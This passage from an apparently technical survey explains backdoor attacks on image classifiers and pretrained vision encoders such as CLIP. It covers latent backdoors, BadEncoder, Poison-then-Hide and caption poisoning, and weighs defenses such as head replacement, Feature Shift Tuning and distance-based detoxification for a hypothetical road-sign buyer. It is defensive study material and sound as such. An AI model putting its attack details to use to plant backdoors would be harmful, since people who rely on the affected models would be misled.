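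Their plots offer limited support for a general rule about poisoning rates, because they cover one attack and t-SNE distorts the distances between groups. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) report results in *Trap and Replace* that don't fit such a rule. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and trained a small WideResNet, an image network related to ResNet-18, on it in the ordinary way. They then froze the lower layers, replaced the last three (two convolutional and one fully connected), and trained the new layers from scratch on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set.

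Min and colleagues' results suggest that attack success rates at that poisoning rate would be below 5%. Wang and colleagues instead found 27% for SIG, which overlays a wave pattern, 46% for a label-consistent attack, 52% for a watermark trigger and 99.99% for an attack with invisible noise. Their replacement went deeper than Min and colleagues' linear probing and used fresh weights, so it should have removed more of the backdoor.

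Their plot for the invisible noise explains the last figure. The network gave cars with the trigger the features of airplanes, the target class, so images with the trigger can imitate the target class at a 10% poisoning rate too. The trigger and the network seem to matter as well as the rate, and the two papers differ in both. Even if the agency learned the supplier's poisoning rate, it couldn't tell from the rate alone whether a new head would be enough.

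### Confining the backdoor to the head

Wang and colleagues propose to change the original training so that the backdoor ends up in layers that are easy to replace. They attach a second head to the extractor, which has to reconstruct the input image from the features. The whole network trains on the poisoned data with the loss

classification loss + λ × reconstruction loss,

where λ sets the weight of the second task. Reconstruction forces the extractor to keep visual detail about the whole image, which leaves it less free to turn a triggered car into an airplane. The classification head has no such constraint, so the link from trigger to target class tends to form there. After training, the defender discards both heads and trains a new classification head on clean data, with the extractor frozen.

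Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, reinitializing and retraining the upper layers reduced the average attack success rate from 97.95% to 4.75%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.9%. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the attack success rate fell from 97.94% to 1.41%, and clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

Both steps are necessary. When the researchers trained with the reconstruction task but kept the old head, four attacks still succeeded 92% to 99.96% of the time. The old head could respond to the trigger, so the extractor's features must still have contained it, since an extractor that discarded the trigger couldn't reconstruct the triggered image. In their plot, though, triggered cars now lay close to clean cars instead of resembling airplanes, the target class. The trigger had become more like a separate feature, and a new head trained on clean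 images had no reason to connect it with airplanes.

The head also had to be large enough to contain the backdoor. When the researchers used the same training but defined the head as only the final fully connected layer, four attacks still succeeded 96% to 99.99% of the time after that layer was replaced. The Blended attack succeeded 97% of the time, although linear probing had almost eliminated it at this poisoning rate in Min and colleagues' tests. Replacing a five-layer head gave success rates similar to replacing the three-layer head, but clean accuracy fell to 73–77% because there was too little clean data to train so many new layers.

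The road agency can't use this method on a finished network, because the method requires the poisoned training set and control of the training, and the agency has neither. It could ask the supplier to train this way, which might help if someone else had poisoned the supplier's data. But a dishonest supplier could ignore the request or add a backdoor afterwards.

### Moving the features away from the old head

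A buyer who has only the finished network needs another way to separate the trigger from the target class. In Min and colleagues' table, the frozen random head does this by forcing the extractor to move the features of every class until the head classifies them correctly. The extractor is adjusted to fit clean images, and the features of triggered images often don't move with theirs. If the new head can also train, it adapts to the existing features, so the extractor doesn't have to change as much. In the t-SNE plots for the Blended attack, triggered images stayed mixed with the target class when both parts trained and separated from it when the new head was frozen.

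A random head that never trains costs clean accuracy. Min and colleagues therefore developed Feature Shift Tuning, in which the head trains but a penalty keeps it away from the supplier's head. If w is the new head's weights, w_old the supplier's, and θ the weights of the extractor, the method minimizes

classification loss(w, θ) + α⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖.

The term in angle brackets multiplies the matching weights of the two heads and sums the products. Because the heads have the same length, this sum equals ‖w_old‖² times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when the heads are identical, zero when they are at right angles, and most negative when they point in opposite directions. The penalty therefore favors a new head that opposes the old one over one that merely differs from it. Without the fixed length, training could reduce the total without limit by growing the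 new head in the direction opposite to w_old.

Each training run starts with a randomly initialized head and the supplier's extractor. At every step, the method updates the extractor using only the classification loss. It updates the head using both terms, then rescales it to its required length.

In the first two features of the earlier example, the supplier's head is (−1, 1), so clean speed-limit signs at (0, 1) score 1 and clean stop signs at (1, 0) score −1. Suppose the penalty reverses the head to (1, −1). The extractor then has to swap the two groups to classify the clean signs correctly. If a triggered stop sign stays at (0, 1), where clean speed-limit signs used to be, its score is now −1 and it gets the label "stop". But if the retrained extractor moves the triggered sign along with the speed-limit signs, the backdoor survives. The method doesn't guarantee either outcome, so the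 evidence for it has to come from experiments.

In Min and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10, Feature Shift Tuning reduced the average attack success rate to 0.52% and lost about one point of clean accuracy. These averages cover 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with no poisoning rate above 5%. The method also worked against an attack designed to mix the triggered and clean features. With only 50 trusted images, the overall attack success rate stayed below 2%. On VGG19, applying the penalty to the last layer alone failed, and the researchers had to extend it to all the layers of the classifier.

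The simpler procedures gave very different results on other data. The table shows success rates averaged over several attacks with poisoning rates of 5% or less.

| Data and network | Untreated | New head, all layers trained | New frozen head, extractor trained | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.81% | 43.90% | 11.75% | 0.52% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 82.13% | 67.04% | 43.87% | 0.41% |
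| Tiny-ImageNet, Swin Transformer | 95.41% | 1.90% | 0.01% | 0.19% |

The second row matters most to the road agency. On traffic signs, networks given a new head and then trained in all layers still classified an average of two-thirds of triggered images as the target class. For BadNet with 0.5% poisoning, the network classified all of them that way.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the same procedure almost eliminated the backdoors but lowered clean accuracy by nearly 5 points. The freshly initialized frozen head lowered it by almost 14. These networks began as a clean pretrained Swin Transformer and learned the backdoor during ten passes of further training at a low learning rate, whereas the ResNet-18 networks learned it from the start. The contrast resembles Adi and colleagues' finding that marks added to a finished network are easier to remove. The architecture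 and the number of classes also differ, so the timing of the backdoor is only one possible cause.

Feature Shift Tuning did less well in an independent test. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) applied it to ResNet-18 networks trained on data that was 10% poisoned, using clean data equal to 5% of the training set. After tuning, the average success rate of six attacks was 39.93% on CIFAR-10 and 35.53% on GTSRB. The BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets, whereas Min and colleagues had reduced its success rate to 0.02% or less on both at poisoning rates of 5% and below. Some other attacks, such as one that slightly warps the image, succeeded only between 0% and about 2% of the time.

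This experiment used a higher poisoning rate than the low-rate experiments, which should have made removal easier if Min and colleagues' account is right. The papers use the same type of network and two of the same datasets, so the difference in results may come from tuning choices such as α or from details of the triggers. The agency would face the same uncertainty because it has no triggered images on which to choose α.

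Iwahana and colleagues' own method also relies on the supplier's head. For each class, they calculate the smallest single shift in the features that would make this head assign every clean image to that class. Backdoor training tends to make the shift unusually small for the target class. In their tests, the target class stood out on all three datasets, and its shift closely resembled the change caused by the real trigger. They then fine-tune the network to keep the correct labels when the shift is applied, which reduced the average attack success rate to about 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB at 10% poisoning. Because the supplier's head contains information about the backdoor, a buyer should keep a copy after replacing it.

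### Malware classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues tested the same procedures on networks that classify software as malicious or harmless. The attacker wants malware with a trigger to pass as harmless. The researchers poisoned between 0.5% and 5% of the training data. On AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, the trigger protected only one family of malware. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

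| Poisoning rate | Untreated | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | New head, all layers trained | New frozen head, extractor trained | Feature Shift Tuning | PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82.91 | 98.69 | 81.53 | 82.36 | 70.38 | 81.12 | 3.83 |
| 1% | 99.90 | 99.90 | 100 | 98.62 | 97.07 | 98.76 | 13.26 |
| 2% | 99.45 | 98.86 | 100 | 56.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.73 |
| 5% | 99.72 | 100 | 100 | 99.90 | 56.09 | 1.90 | 0.89 |

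Linear probing and full fine-tuning failed at all four poisoning rates. The methods that change the features did well only at rates of 2% or more, and even there results with the frozen new head were erratic. At 1% and below, Feature Shift Tuning also failed. These results are consistent with Min and colleagues' claim that backdoors from small amounts of poisoned data are hard to remove, but they contradict Feature Shift Tuning's near-perfect record on images.

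On EMBER, a set of Windows programs, every procedure in the table except PBP left the attack success rate above 99% at every poisoning rate. The trigger there can also fool a network that never saw poisoned data. It probably works largely by adding features that even a clean classifier would treat as evidence that a program is harmless. A new head has to use that same evidence to recognize harmless programs, so replacing the head gives little protection.

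PBP, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, keeps the supplier's layers but tries to find the weights responsible for the backdoor. It uses the averages and variances of activations that the network's batch normalization layers stored during training. These partly reflect any poisoned data the supplier trained on. PBP trains a fresh network on clean data while making its activations match the stored values, and marks the weights with the largest gradients as suspicious. It then adds a little random noise to the supplier's network and fine-tunes it. In alternate rounds, it reverses the updates to the suspicious weights, which pushes them away from the solution that ordinary fine-tuning would restore.

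On EMBER, PBP reduced the success rate to between 15% and 18%. Clean accuracy fell from about 99% to 96.5%, so the detector made more than three times as many errors on ordinary programs.

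## How far down the replacement must go

A supplier who expects the buyer to replace the head can place the backdoor beneath it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, call this a latent backdoor, because it is tied to features inside the network and not to an output label. The supplier picks an internal layer, k, and trains the network so that any input with the trigger produces nearly the same activations at that layer as a clean example of the target class. If Fₖ(x) is the output of the first k layers, T(x) an input with the trigger, and t a clean example of the target class, then

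Fₖ(T(x)) ≈ Fₖ(t).

An attacker can deliberately build a trigger that makes inputs resemble the target class at a chosen layer k. As long as the first k layers stay frozen, new layers that recognize the target class will assign triggered inputs to it about as reliably as genuine examples of that class.

The target doesn't have to be a class that the supplied network recognizes. Before release, Yao and colleagues put back the original output layer, which has no label for the target, so no test of the supplied network's answers can reveal the backdoor. The buyer later completes the backdoor by adding the target class. Suppose the road agency buys a network for German signs and adapts it to US signs, adding the class "US stop sign" and training a new head on its own trusted photographs. The head learns which features mean "stop", and the supplied layers already produce those features for any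 sign with the trigger.

### Tests with pictures from outside sources

Yao and colleagues tested almost exactly this case and two others. In all three, the attacker had no access to the buyer's training data and collected pictures of the target elsewhere.

| Buyer's task | Attacker's pictures of the target | Attack success rate | Average with a single picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| US traffic signs | Smartphone photos of stop signs | 100% | 67.1% |
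| Irises of eight volunteers | Five irises cropped from headshots found online | 90.8% | 77.1% |
| Politicians' faces | Ten headshots found online | 99.8% | 90.0% |

The network supplied for the first task was trained on German signs. The other two tasks started from VGG-Face, a 16-layer network that recognizes celebrities, so the iris backdoor survived a change from whole faces to eyes. For the politicians, the researchers also planted backdoors targeting several people at once, since a supplier may not know whom the buyer will add. The success rate stayed near 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

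These tests are realistic about where the attacker's pictures come from, but they favor the attacker because the buyer always froze exactly the layers that the attacker had counted on. Yao and colleagues also don't describe photographing a physical trigger like the Post-it note that Gu and colleagues photographed.

### Cutting below the backdoor

Yao and colleagues tested what happens when the buyer trains more layers, using a face-recognition task with 65 people and about 6,000 training images. They placed the backdoor at layer 14 of VGG-Face, the first of its three fully connected layers, and varied how many layers stayed frozen. The attack succeeded every time when the first 14 or 15 layers were frozen, but its success rate fell to 0% when training included any layer before the 14th.

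The match at layer 14 carries over to the layers above it, but it need not exist in the layers below. A small example shows the difference. As before, let the lower layers give a clean stop sign the features (1, 0, 0), a clean speed-limit sign (0, 1, 0), and a stop sign with the yellow square (1, 0, 5). The supplier now adds a layer with two outputs:

u₁ = r(z₁ − z₃) and u₂ = r(z₂ + 0.2z₃),

where r sets negative values to zero. A clean stop sign becomes (1, 0) and a clean speed-limit sign becomes (0, 1). The stop sign with the square also becomes (0, 1). If the agency cuts above this layer, no new head can tell the triggered sign from a speed-limit sign. If it cuts below, its new layers receive (1, 0, 5), where the trigger has its own feature and the evidence for "stop" is intact. A deeper cut can therefore turn a backdoor that no new head can remove into one that fresh layers will usually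 weaken.

Replacing all the fully connected layers isn't always deep enough. Yao and colleagues' traffic-sign network has six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and the backdoor was at the last convolutional layer. The buyer trained both fully connected layers, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Reinitializing those layers would have made little difference, because the backdoor was below them.

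In the researchers' four applications, the lowest layer at which the attack worked well was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one. They attribute this to the size of the earlier layers' outputs, which made it hard to produce the match in training, and they expect that an attacker with more data and computing power could target earlier layers. A buyer therefore can't treat the result of this one attack from 2019 as a limit on how low a backdoor can go.

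### What a deeper cut costs

In the layer-14 experiment, clean accuracy fell as the buyer trained more layers on the same photographs. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones.

Retraining a second layer doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, though. For comparison, the researchers adapted a clean VGG-Face network to a set of iris images from 520 people. Training only the last layer gave 90.4% accuracy, and training the last two gave 94.4%. The upper layers had learned to tell celebrities' faces apart, so the iris task probably benefited from changing them. On the face task, training two layers instead of one barely changed accuracy, from 97.4% to 97.7%.

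Those experiments updated the supplier's weights, except in the new output layer. Reinitialized layers must learn more from the trusted data because reinitializing also discards useful starting values. In VGG-Face, a new output layer for 65 people has 4,096 × 65 weights, or about 266,000. The layer beneath it has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 17 million. Layer 14 receives roughly 25,000 values from the convolutional layers and has about 103 million weights. A buyer who reinitialized everything from layer 14 up would have to train about 120 million weights, nearly 90% of the network, on about 6,000 photographs.

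Counting weights somewhat exaggerates how much trusted data retraining needs, because networks can generalize well with far more weights than training examples. But it does show why replacing what looks like a small part of the network on a diagram can require a lot of data. ResNet-18 has no huge fully connected layers, but the last of its four groups of convolutional blocks contains about three-quarters of its weights. Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem with their five-layer head.

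### Choosing the depth without knowing the layer

The buyer doesn't know which layer the supplier used for a backdoor, and the supplier can influence where the buyer cuts. A network intended for reuse often comes with instructions on which layers to freeze. Yao and colleagues' attacker recommends freezing at least the layers that contain the backdoor. That advice would not have looked odd in 2019, when the Google and Facebook tutorials they cite suggested training only the last layer.

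The agency might ignore the instructions, try several cuts, and keep whichever gives the best accuracy on its own test photographs. But if training more layers lowers clean accuracy, this procedure favors the shallow cuts that a latent backdoor survives. To remove the backdoor, the agency would have to accept lower accuracy even though it can't measure the backdoor.

Yao and colleagues suggest estimating the earliest layer that a practical attacker could use, either from the network's architecture or by simulating the attack on the supplied network. They recommend training "the layers after that". Taken literally, this stops one layer short, since their argument shows that the backdoor survives if its layer and all layers below it stay frozen. The buyer needs to train the suspected layer as well, and preferably some below it in case the supplier was more capable than the simulated attacker.

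Training every layer would avoid the guesswork. Yao and colleagues call it the ideal defense, but they doubt that a buyer who needs a pretrained network has enough data for it. Training a layer also doesn't guarantee that it changes enough.

### Why trained layers may stay close to the supplier's

In the two-output example, the square's feature, z₃, is zero on every clean sign, so fine-tuning all the layers leaves its weights, −1 and 0.2, unchanged. The backdoor survives even though the agency has trained the layer that contains it. Reinitializing that layer would have replaced both weights.

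In real networks too, as *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* found, fine-tuned weights often stay in a region where the backdoor still works. To see why, the researchers examined the straight line from the supplier's weights, θ₀, to the fine-tuned weights, θ₁:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀).

At t = 0 the network is as supplied, at t = 1 it is fine-tuned, and at t = 2 it has moved twice as far in the same direction. Two losses were measured at each point, one on clean images and one on triggered images labeled with the target class. The loss on triggered images is low while the backdoor works.

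Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for all four attacks except BadNets. A little beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the attack success rate dropped, with little harm to the clean loss. So fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

The researchers explain the rise with a standard approximation. If the supplier's weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, then

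backdoor loss at θ(t) − backdoor loss at θ₀ ≈ (t²/2) dᵀHd,

where d = θ₁ − θ₀ and H describes how steeply the backdoor loss curves around θ₀. Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the rise. However, a minimum can be flat in some directions. If clean training changes only weights that have no effect on triggered inputs, dᵀHd is zero, and moving further the same way does nothing. The argument explains why distance can help without showing that it must.

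Distance-Driven Detoxification pushes chosen weights as far as possible from the supplier's values and adds a penalty when the loss on clean data exceeds a small threshold. By default, it chooses the weights of the linear layers, although the other layers train too. Its developers limit the choice because moving a large part of the network far from the supplier's values would make it overfit a small dataset, as replacing more layers would.

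They also fix the size of the chosen weights, so the greatest distance comes from reversing their direction, as in Feature Shift Tuning. Unlike Feature Shift Tuning, which starts from a reinitialized head, this method starts from the supplier's.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, ordinary fine-tuning left the Blended attack with a success rate of 96.11%. Distance-Driven Detoxification reduced it to 0.22%, with clean accuracy half a point lower than after fine-tuning. The defense is weaker if the buyer insists on keeping more accuracy. When the researchers quadrupled the penalty for clean loss, the attack's success rate rose to 23.36%.

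A supplier can also make the backdoor harder to remove by training the network toward a flat region, where the loss changes little as the weights move. With the strongest version of this training that the researchers tried, the BadNets attack succeeded 71.24% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 26.30% with the weakest. Distance-Driven Detoxification still kept the success rate to 1.24% against the strongest version.

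The method also worked with 2,500 computer-generated images in place of real ones, holding three attacks to success rates of 1.11% or less. The agency could supplement its photographs with such images if it trusts the image generator. But none of the seven attacks in the main comparison was a latent backdoor, so the results don't show how far the weights would have to move to break a match that the supplier built at an internal layer.

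Yao and colleagues' backdoor disappeared under ordinary fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with these findings. But their buyer had a new output layer and 65 new people to recognize, so the initial errors were large and training probably changed the lower layers considerably. A network that already performs the buyer's task makes few errors on the trusted data, so fine-tuning tends to change it little. The latent trigger may also be fragile, since it depends on a precise match between two sets of features.

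### Resetting selected neurons

A cut discards every weight above it, whether or not that weight is related to the backdoor. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues instead reset selected weights in individual neurons, so they can target a backdoor low in the network without replacing whole layers.

To find the neurons involved in the backdoor, Lin and colleagues copy the supplied network and train the copy in reverse on clean images, raising the loss until accuracy drops to about 10%. They then add up how much each neuron's weights have changed. When they repeated the procedure with triggered images, largely the same neurons changed most. A buyer can therefore look for these neurons without knowing the trigger. Lin and colleagues suggest that the neurons respond more strongly to triggered images than to clean ones,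 which makes them change more easily in either kind of reverse training.

The method returns to the original network and takes the 15% of neurons with the largest changes. Among all their weights, it sets the 70% that changed most to zero. Lin and colleagues call this reinitialization, although the weights don't receive new random values. Like starting a linear head at zero, this avoids dependence on random weights. The network can still learn because its other weights remain.

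The buyer then fine-tunes the network on the trusted data, which was 5% of the full dataset in these experiments. Lin and colleagues add the size of the loss gradient to the loss as a penalty, because neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients than those in clean ones. The table shows clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in rounded percentages, at each stage for four attacks on CIFAR-10. The LF attack uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger.

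| Stage | BadNets | Blended | LF | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After setting weights to zero | 80.9 / 0 | 82.7 / 0 | 82.4 / 0 | 83.1 / 0 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 90.7 / 1.7 | 91.4 / 6.4 | 91.5 / 5.6 | 91.1 / 7.6 |
| After fine-tuning with the penalty | 90.7 / 1.4 | 91.6 / 2.6 | 91.2 / 2.6 | 91.6 / 1.7 |

The more selective reset alone removed the backdoors but lowered accuracy by about ten points. Resetting all the weights of the chosen neurons until the attacks stopped working left accuracy at only 70% to 76%. Fine-tuning on the small clean dataset was enough to repair the damage from the more selective reset. It also brought back a little of each backdoor, even though the data contained no triggers, presumably because the remaining weights still carried part of it.

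The full method reduced the average success rate of eight attacks to 2.18%, compared with 34.75% for ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly raised average clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks to 1.01% but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. It was less effective when the supplier had poisoned only 1% of the training data. Lin and colleagues suspect that at this low rate the relevant neurons change less during reverse training and are harder to identify. This weakness is awkward for a buyer because Min and colleagues found that low poisoning rates can also defeat linear probing and full fine-tuning.

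### A backdoor that survives full fine-tuning

Training every layer may not make a buyer safe, even with enough data, although Yao and colleagues' results might suggest otherwise. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that survives this training. It sits in a pretrained encoder, a general-purpose feature extractor that buyers adapt to their own tasks. Before release, the encoder learns a task similar to the buyer's, and its features link the trigger to the target class. Further training then suppresses its visible response to the trigger, but the response returns when the buyer fine-tunes the whole encoder on clean images.

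In the test most relevant to a buyer, the attacker used RESISC, a set of aerial and satellite images in 45 classes, and the buyer fine-tuned on UC Merced, which has 21 classes. The target class, "parking lot", appears in both. Since the number of classes differed, the buyer's output layer was presumably new.

The table gives the strict success rate that Jin and colleagues report, which is the share of images without parking lots that the network labels "parking lot" only when the trigger is present. By the ordinary measure, which also counts images of real parking lots, Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor had a success rate of 5.43% on ResNet-50, close to what an accurate clean network would show.

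| Encoder | Clean accuracy with Poison-then-Hide | Poison-then-Hide | Latent backdoor from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.00% | 87.46% | 0.14% |
| CLIP | 92.27% | 48.91% | 0.62% |
| DINOv2 | 91.34% | 39.74% | 0.87% |

CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, and DINOv2 on images without labels. The last column matches Yao and colleagues' finding that training below the chosen layer destroys their backdoor. The column beside it shows that this defense worked only against backdoors that depend on frozen layers.

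More trusted data doesn't necessarily help. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the buyer had about 200 times as many images as the attacker, yet the attack still succeeded 55.29% of the time by the ordinary measure, and the network's accuracy on clean images was 97.59%.

Jin and colleagues attribute the backdoor's survival partly to the attacker having trained the encoder on the buyer's task. They compared saved versions of the poisoned network with about equally strong backdoors but different accuracy on the task. The more accurate versions tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Clean training changes an encoder's features less when they already suit the task, much as in the fine-tuning experiments above. This can't be the whole explanation, because another attack's encoder was also fairly accurate on the task, and its backdoor still mostly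 failed. Jin and colleagues say they haven't established why fine-tuning reactivates theirs.

The attack works only if the supplier anticipates the buyer's type of task and the target class, and has images similar enough to the buyer's. When an encoder was prepared with photographs of house numbers and the buyer fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the strict success rate fell to 0.04%. The buyer also used a fresh head, but that probably wasn't the cause, because networks fine-tuned on house numbers, with their heads unchanged, reached only 1.07% when given handwritten digits. A supplier to the road agency could easily meet these conditions, because it knows that the agency classifies road signs and can photograph stop signs itself.

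The attack also failed when the buyer's data contained clean, correctly labeled copies of all the images the attacker had poisoned. With copies of a quarter or half of them, the results varied widely from run to run. A buyer can't arrange to have these copies without knowing which images the attacker used.

Several defenses seemed to work until the buyer trained the network again. Pruning the fine-tuned ResNet-50 (removing the neurons least active on clean images) reduced the attack success rate from 87% to 20% but lowered accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the attack success rate to 48%. A buyer who tests a repaired network and then fine-tunes it again may therefore end up with a backdoor that the test missed.

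CLIP-Inspector, which reconstructs a likely trigger and uses it to repair the network, did work on CLIP. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the ordinary success rate to 2.15%, about the rate expected from an accurate clean network with 45 classes. Clean accuracy was 95.07%. Jin and colleagues had to adapt the method to full fine-tuning, and because it is specific to CLIP, it doesn't protect a buyer with a ResNet-50.

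Jin and colleagues tried full fine-tuning, but they didn't test reinitializing the encoder's upper blocks. Reinitializing might work better because it would discard whatever part of the backdoor lies in those blocks. It would fail if the lower blocks already gave triggered images the target's features. Their experiments don't locate the backdoor within the encoder, so a buyer can't use them to decide how many blocks to replace.

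## Pretrained vision encoders

So far the supplier has mostly delivered a finished classifier, and the customer has replaced its head as a precaution. Many suppliers deliver only an encoder, without a head. The road agency, like any other customer, has to train a head on its own photographs before it can use such an encoder to recognize signs. Training a new head on trusted data is therefore part of ordinary use, and an attacker will design the backdoor to survive it.

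In the earlier notation, the supplier delivers the encoder g and the agency provides the head h. The agency therefore has no head from the supplier to discard, and replacing its own head leaves g unchanged. Any further protection has to come from changing g or from checking what it does with each image.

### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning is a common way to train an encoder on unlabeled images. One version, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and blurring it. The encoder and a small extra network, the projection head, turn each copy into a vector z. Training makes the vectors of two copies of the same image more similar and those of different images less similar. If copies i and j come from the same image, the loss for the pair is

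ℓ(i, j) = −log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)],

where the sum covers every copy in the batch except i. The function sim is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Buyers normally use the encoder's own output and ignore the projection head.

CLIP applies the same idea to images and captions. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption get similar features. A buyer can then build a classifier without any training, which is called zero-shot classification. For each class c, the text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a stop sign" into a vector t_c, and the classifier picks the class with the highest sim(g(x), t_c). This amounts to a linear head whose weights come from the text encoder,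 so the buyer relies on the supplier for the head as well as the image encoder.

### A trigger that copies one picture

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, designed a backdoor for encoders whose buyers train their own heads. The attacker starts from a clean encoder g and needs a picture r of the target class, which can come from the internet. The altered encoder g′ has three properties:

g′(T(x)) ≈ g′(r), g′(r) ≈ g(r), and g′(x) ≈ g(x).

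The first gives every triggered image nearly the same features as the reference picture. The second keeps the reference picture's features close to those from the clean encoder, so a head that would have recognized the picture probably still does. The third preserves the features of clean images, and so the buyer's accuracy on them. The backdoor therefore falls under the case where the trigger imitates the target class.

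Jia and colleagues tested this with their own SimCLR encoders, an encoder Google trained on ImageNet, and OpenAI's CLIP. The attacker had no access to the buyer's training data. Except in the zero-shot tests, the buyer trained a head with two hidden layers on clean images. The table shows some of the results. SVHN is a set of photographs of house-number digits. The attack success rates count all triggered test images, including those whose correct label is the target class.

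| Encoder and head | Task and target class | Clean accuracy, clean / backdoored encoder | Attack success rate, clean / backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10, new head | GTSRB, priority sign | 81.84% / 82.27% | 2.79% / 98.64% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10, new head | SVHN, digit one | 58.50% / 69.32% | 37.53% / 99.14% |
| SimCLR on CIFAR-10, new head | STL-10, truck | 76.14% / 76.18% | 10.38% / 99.73% |
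| Google's encoder, new head | GTSRB, priority sign | 76.53% / 78.42% | 5.47% / 98.93% |
| CLIP, new head | GTSRB, priority sign | 82.36% / 82.14% | 5.37% / 99.33% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | GTSRB, stop sign | 29.83% / 29.84% | 1.96% / 99.82% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL-10, truck | 94.60% / 92.80% | 10.08% / 99.96% |

Checking clean accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor to any of these buyers. On house numbers, the backdoored encoder was about 11 points more accurate than the clean one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training needed to plant the backdoor also improved the features for these noisy images. The attack also worked on CLIP's zero-shot sign classifier, which classified only 30% of clean signs correctly.

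The design and training of the new head made little difference to the attack. On STL-10, Jia and colleagues varied the size of the head's hidden layers, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and the attack's success rate stayed between 94% and almost 100%. The supplier also doesn't need the original training images. An attack that altered the CIFAR-10 encoder using pictures of food still succeeded 93% of the time on traffic signs and 98% on STL-10.

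The trigger in the SimCLR tests was a white square covering nearly a tenth of the image, which is much more conspicuous than a Post-it note on a stop sign. For traffic signs, a square of about that size was the smallest that worked well with the encoder trained on CIFAR-10, but a much smaller one was enough with the encoder trained on STL-10.

Jia and colleagues also adapted Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor to these encoders, using the same single picture of the target class. It succeeded at most about 24% of the time, even when the attacker had half the test images of the other classes. BadEncoder stayed above 98% in the same comparison. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to BadEncoder changing the encoder directly, whereas the latent backdoor enters through a classifier built on top of it.

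### When the new head doesn't recognize the picture

The supplier still depends on the buyer's head to give the reference picture the target label. In the margin condition m > L × e, e is the distance between the triggered features and the reference features, which the supplier makes small by training the encoder. But the supplier doesn't control m, the new head's margin on the reference picture.

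Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks as references for STL-10. The head recognized the first as a truck, and the attack succeeded 99.73% of the time. The head misclassified the other two, and the success rates were 11.64% and 0.23%. An attacker can guard against this by using several pictures, and with all three the success rate was 99.24%.

The trigger was probably still doing harm with the third reference picture, even though the head labeled only 0.23% of the triggered images "truck", or about 18 out of 8,000. About a tenth of the STL-10 test images are trucks, and a head on a clean encoder labels about 10% of the triggered images "truck". Nearly all the real trucks must therefore have lost their correct label when the trigger was present, probably because the head gave triggered images whatever wrong label it gave the reference picture.

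The same reasoning suggests that the attack can be dangerous even when the buyer's task doesn't include the target class. Suppose the supplier prepared the encoder with a picture of a truck and the agency uses the encoder for road signs. The agency's head has no label for trucks, but it has to give the truck's features some label. If the encoder gives all triggered signs nearly those features, the head will tend to give them the same label, whether they show "stop" or "yield". The supplier can't choose that label in advance, because it depends on the agency's photographs and training, but almost any label except "stop" is dangerous for a stop sign.

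Jia and colleagues tested their encoders on tasks without the target class but measured only clean accuracy there, which stayed about the same or improved. A buyer can't conclude from these tests that the trigger is harmless on an unrelated task.

### Poisoned captions from the web

An honest supplier can also deliver a backdoored encoder. Suppliers train models like CLIP on images and captions gathered from the internet, and nobody checks most of them by hand. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studies an attacker who controls only a tiny part of this data and cannot influence the training or what buyers do later.

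"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" tested a backdoor attack on CLIP-style models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, trained on 3 million captioned images. The trigger was a small checkerboard patch covering about half a percent of the image, and the poisoned images had captions that mentioned the target class. When 300 images (0.01%) were poisoned, the attack succeeded 50% of the time against zero-shot classifiers. Poisoning did not significantly lower any model's zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

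A poisoning rate can be misleading at this scale. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 images and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million images, the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisoned images, it weakened only once the training set reached 2 million. Larger networks also learned the backdoor more reliably, from never with 1 million weights to every time with 30 million. Collecting more data and training a bigger encoder may therefore give a supplier little protection.

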